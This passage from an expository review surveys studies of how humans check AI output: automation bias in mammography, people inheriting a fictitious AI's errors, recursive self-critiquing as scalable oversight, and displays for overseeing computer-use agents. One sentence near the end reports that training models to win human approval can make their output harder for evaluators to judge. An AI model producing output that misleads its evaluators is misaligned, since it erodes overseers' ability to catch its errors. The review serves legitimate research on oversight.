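In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose after each judgment whether to see the AI's marks, and did so for only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than students who always saw the marks immediately (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). A grading program that hides the AI's reasons until the teacher asks for them might have the same effect.

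Rare targets also seem to make incomplete AI advice more harmful. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used an artificial search task modeled on mammography. When the AI marked likely locations, people were more likely to miss the targets it had not marked, and this increase was larger when targets were rare. The increase did not occur when people used the AI interactively. The student's false last sentence in the coat example is an unmarked target of this kind.

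*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. It compared the original screening decisions with those of radiologists who read the same images for the study.

| Who read the mammograms | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 2% |
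| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to report it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ability to distinguish cases with cancer from those without, measured by d′, also fell from roughly 2.4 to 1.3. The study radiologists lacked the earlier images and medical histories that the original radiologists had.

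The AI was set to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening. On its own, it caught 69% of the cancers and flagged 4% of the healthy women. Seeing its verdicts moved the rates of the study's radiologists toward the AI's and cut their average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Teachers who review a strict AI's grades may similarly become stricter, even if they read each answer before accepting a verdict.

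In these experiments cancers became rare, which corresponds to flaws in the student's work becoming rare. The AI still made many mistakes, and in Kunar's experiment it was wrong on more than a quarter of the images. There is less evidence on what happens when the AI's own mistakes become rare. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews earlier work and reports that people noticed more failures of an automated system when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people were somewhat less likely to reject wrong advice from a more reliable system, but only when it was highly transparent, and the overall effect of reliability was not significant.

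Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used it less when they saw more errors. This makes it plausible that reviewers grow less wary of a grader that seldom fails, though the experiment did not measure whether people caught the errors. A warning may partly offset this loss of wariness. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people who knew about the drawbacks of an AI's marks relied on them less and still benefited from them.

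### Mistakes that outlast the advice

An AI's errors can also change how reviewers later judge work on their own. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to classify "tissue samples", which were grids of dark and light cells, as positive or negative depending on which color was more common. Each sample came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, which was always wrong when the cells were split 40 to 60 and right otherwise.

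In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI misclassified 22% of these samples, compared with 7% for those who didn't. The second experiment had 199 online participants and added a phase in which nobody had the AI. People misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples while they had its advice and 18% after losing it. People who never had the AI misclassified 5 or 6% throughout. Former users of the AI also tended to classify evenly split samples, which had no right answer, in the direction of its bias.

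The third experiment reversed the order for half of its 197 participants. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples, and 33% when they later worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who started alone misclassified only 7%, but 37% once they worked with the AI. Practicing the task first therefore did not protect them from the AI's errors. Most participants (81%) said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

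If the same thing happens in grading, blind labels become a weaker check on the AI. After a term with an AI that gives credit for keywords, some labelers may give credit for them too, and their labels would then agree with the AI's errors. People who have not worked with that AI would give better reference labels.

The effect is probably weaker for experienced teachers. Vicente and Matute's participants had learned the rule only a few minutes earlier, while a teacher may have applied the same standards for years. The researchers measured the effect right after the AI's advice ended, so the experiments don't show how long it lasts. Part of the effect may have occurred because participants were slow to start looking carefully again, rather than because they had learned a new rule.

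### When the AI is the better grader

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams do worse, on average, than the better of the two would alone. Teams tended to gain accuracy where people had been better than the AI and to lose it where the AI had been better. The tutors who judged praise fit the second pattern, since they made the AI's verdicts less accurate.

So when an AI already grades more accurately than the available reviewers, having them check every grade will probably make the grades worse. Reviewers can still help on the cases they grade more accurately than the AI, as DeepMind's raters did.

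*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar test on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on the questions the AI got right, but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. More generally, people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Showing people the AI's answer can therefore reduce the benefit of routing.

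Even skilled reviewers can be misled by an AI's errors. The tutors would have misjudged about half of the AI's errors even without its advice, so it is hard to say how much better a more skilled group would do. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports a pilot study in which radiologists working without AI missed the abnormality in four chest X-rays only 2.7% of the time. When an AI called the same X-rays normal, they missed it 21 to 33% of the time, depending on the condition. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but nearly all of the misses with AI seem to come from its advice and not from a lack of skill.

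Reviewers who miss most errors can also still be useful against a particular kind of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges had particular trouble noticing what was missing from clinical notes. It cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so they did not share the AI judges' particular trouble with omissions. A teacher with limited time might therefore do best by looking for missing steps that the AI has marked as present.

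### Work the reviewer could not grade alone

When work is too difficult for a reviewer to grade without help, one proposal is to have the reviewer judge criticism of the work instead. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, using multiple-choice questions and 32 graduates, most of whom were full-time data annotators. They randomly assigned people to three stages. In the first, people answered a question. In the second, people saw two of those answers, with the working, and wrote a critique that ended in their own choice of answer. In the third, people saw two answers and two critiques, wrote a critique of the critiques and chose an answer.

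Each group of three figures in the table gives the result for answers, then critiques, then critiques of critiques.

| Test | Accuracy | Minutes | Confidence (1 to 5) | Majority vote of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% / 58% / 61% | 18.4 / 17.0 / 15.8 | 3.1 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 56% |
| School mathematics | 66% / 83% / 91% | 14.6 / 14.6 / 15.5 | 3.2 / 3.9 / 4.0 | 82% |
| Chinese reading | 72% / 79% / 84% | 17.8 / 13.9 / 10.3 | 3.8 / 4.0 / 4.1 | 80% |
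| Figure puzzles | 65% / 75% / 80% | 16.7 / 16.0 / 15.0 | 3.9 / 4.2 / 4.3 | 78% |
| Civil service exam | 70% / 84% / 86% | 16.3 / 15.5 / 12.6 | 3.8 / 4.0 / 4.0 | 84% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, usually without people taking more time. Adding a fourth stage to two of the tests raised it again, to 67% in English and 94% in mathematics. But people at later stages could also see what others had already worked out, which the last column allows for. A critique of critiques builds on four earlier pieces of work, so it takes about as much effort as five separate answers, and it beat a majority vote of five answers by only 2 to 9 points. Its advantage over a vote among critiques that took the same total effort was 0 to 4 points. Each test had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points.

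Wen and colleagues then replaced the earlier human work with answers and critiques by two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on questions that were hard for the participants. The human results now cover four stages, ending with a critique of critiques of critiques, while the AI results cover the first three.

| Test and AI model | People's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Minutes | Confidence (1 to 5) |
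|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% / 53% / 56% / 55% | 46% / 48% / 51% | 23 / 23 / 24 / 17 | 2.2 / 2.6 / 3.2 / 3.1 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% / 69% / 70% / 66% | 63% / 62% / 64% | 23 / 25 / 21 / 23 | 2.2 / 3.4 / 3.6 / 3.5 |
| English, smaller model | 34% / 59% / 67% / 64% | 52% / 62% / 65% | 22 / 18 / 18 / 17 | 3.2 / 3.8 / 3.8 / 3.8 |

People who compared two AI answers chose correctly 2 to 7 points more often than the AI had, although they were less accurate than the AI when working alone. The table leaves out the smallest lead, which was in English with the larger model. This is a better result than the tutors achieved. Seeing two answers may have helped, because a disagreement between them shows that at least one is wrong. When both contain the same mistake, there is no disagreement to alert people to it. The last stage brought no further gain, but where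 accuracy dropped, it was by only one to three questions.

For grading, this suggests giving the reviewer two independent AI grades, perhaps with a critique of each, when the work is too hard to check directly. An itemized format would show which criteria the two graders disagree on. But Wen and colleagues counted how often people reached the right answer, and combined cases with sound and faulty critiques, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often people catch errors in a critique.

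### What stronger models change

Most of the experiments used AI models that are old by late-2026 standards. Saunders and colleagues' critiques of summaries came from a model that predates ChatGPT. Si and colleagues used ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT, Tufano and colleagues' code reviews and the verdicts shown to the tutors all came from versions of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' 2026 experiment still used GPT-4o. Alexander's graders included the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

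Models have become much better at coding in that time, and AI reviewers can now run a program and search the whole project. Progress in grading is harder to measure, since some of the strongest models in Alexander's comparison matched the assistants' marks less closely than weaker models did.

The results about the AI's own output are the most likely to be out of date, such as the 42% of planted issues that GPT-4 found in Tufano and colleagues' programs, or how often CriticGPT invented flaws. A better list also does less harm when it narrows reviewers' search, because fewer issues are left for them to miss. Suppose a program has 100 issues, and reviewers normally find half of those the AI missed, but only a fifth if its list distracts them. If the AI finds 42 issues, distracted reviewers miss about 17 more than they otherwise would. If it finds 90, they miss 3 more.

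Findings about anchoring should remain valid for longer. The Greek teachers responded to a grade that the researchers had chosen, and Vicente and Matute's AI was fictitious, so new models can't make those experiments obsolete. Still, people's attitudes to AI may change as they get used to it, and the errors they have to catch may change too. Research in 2024 found that training language models to win human approval can make it harder for evaluators to judge their output correctly.

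The kind of error an AI makes can matter more than the number of errors. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI described scenes from video games and judged whether they contained a defect. When the AI's judgment was wrong, testers were right 32% of the time without its help and 20% with it. But when the AI had described the scene correctly and only its conclusion was wrong, its help raised testers' accuracy from 37% to 52%. When the description was wrong too, their accuracy fell from 31% to 10%.

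When an itemized grade gives accurate evidence but the wrong verdict, the reviewer has the same chance to catch the mistake as with the first kind of error. Whether stronger graders will be easier or harder to review depends partly on which kind of error remains. If they make fewer errors where the reason contradicts the verdict, a larger share of their remaining errors will come with a reason that supports the wrong verdict.

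No one appears to have repeated the CriticGPT experiment or Tufano and colleagues' study with models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent experiments, people checked other kinds of work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), they checked whether debt-collection cases met a list of legal requirements. When an AI helped with each requirement and cited the relevant documents, people made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked 24 to 34% faster, whereas Tufano and colleagues' reviewers had saved no time. These are strong results for help organized by criterion, especially when the AI can cite a document that contains the answer. But the study compared this help with no AI help, and the overall gains do not show how people responded when the AI was wrong.

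In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people look for errors in the work of an AI agent that uses a computer. Their new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.
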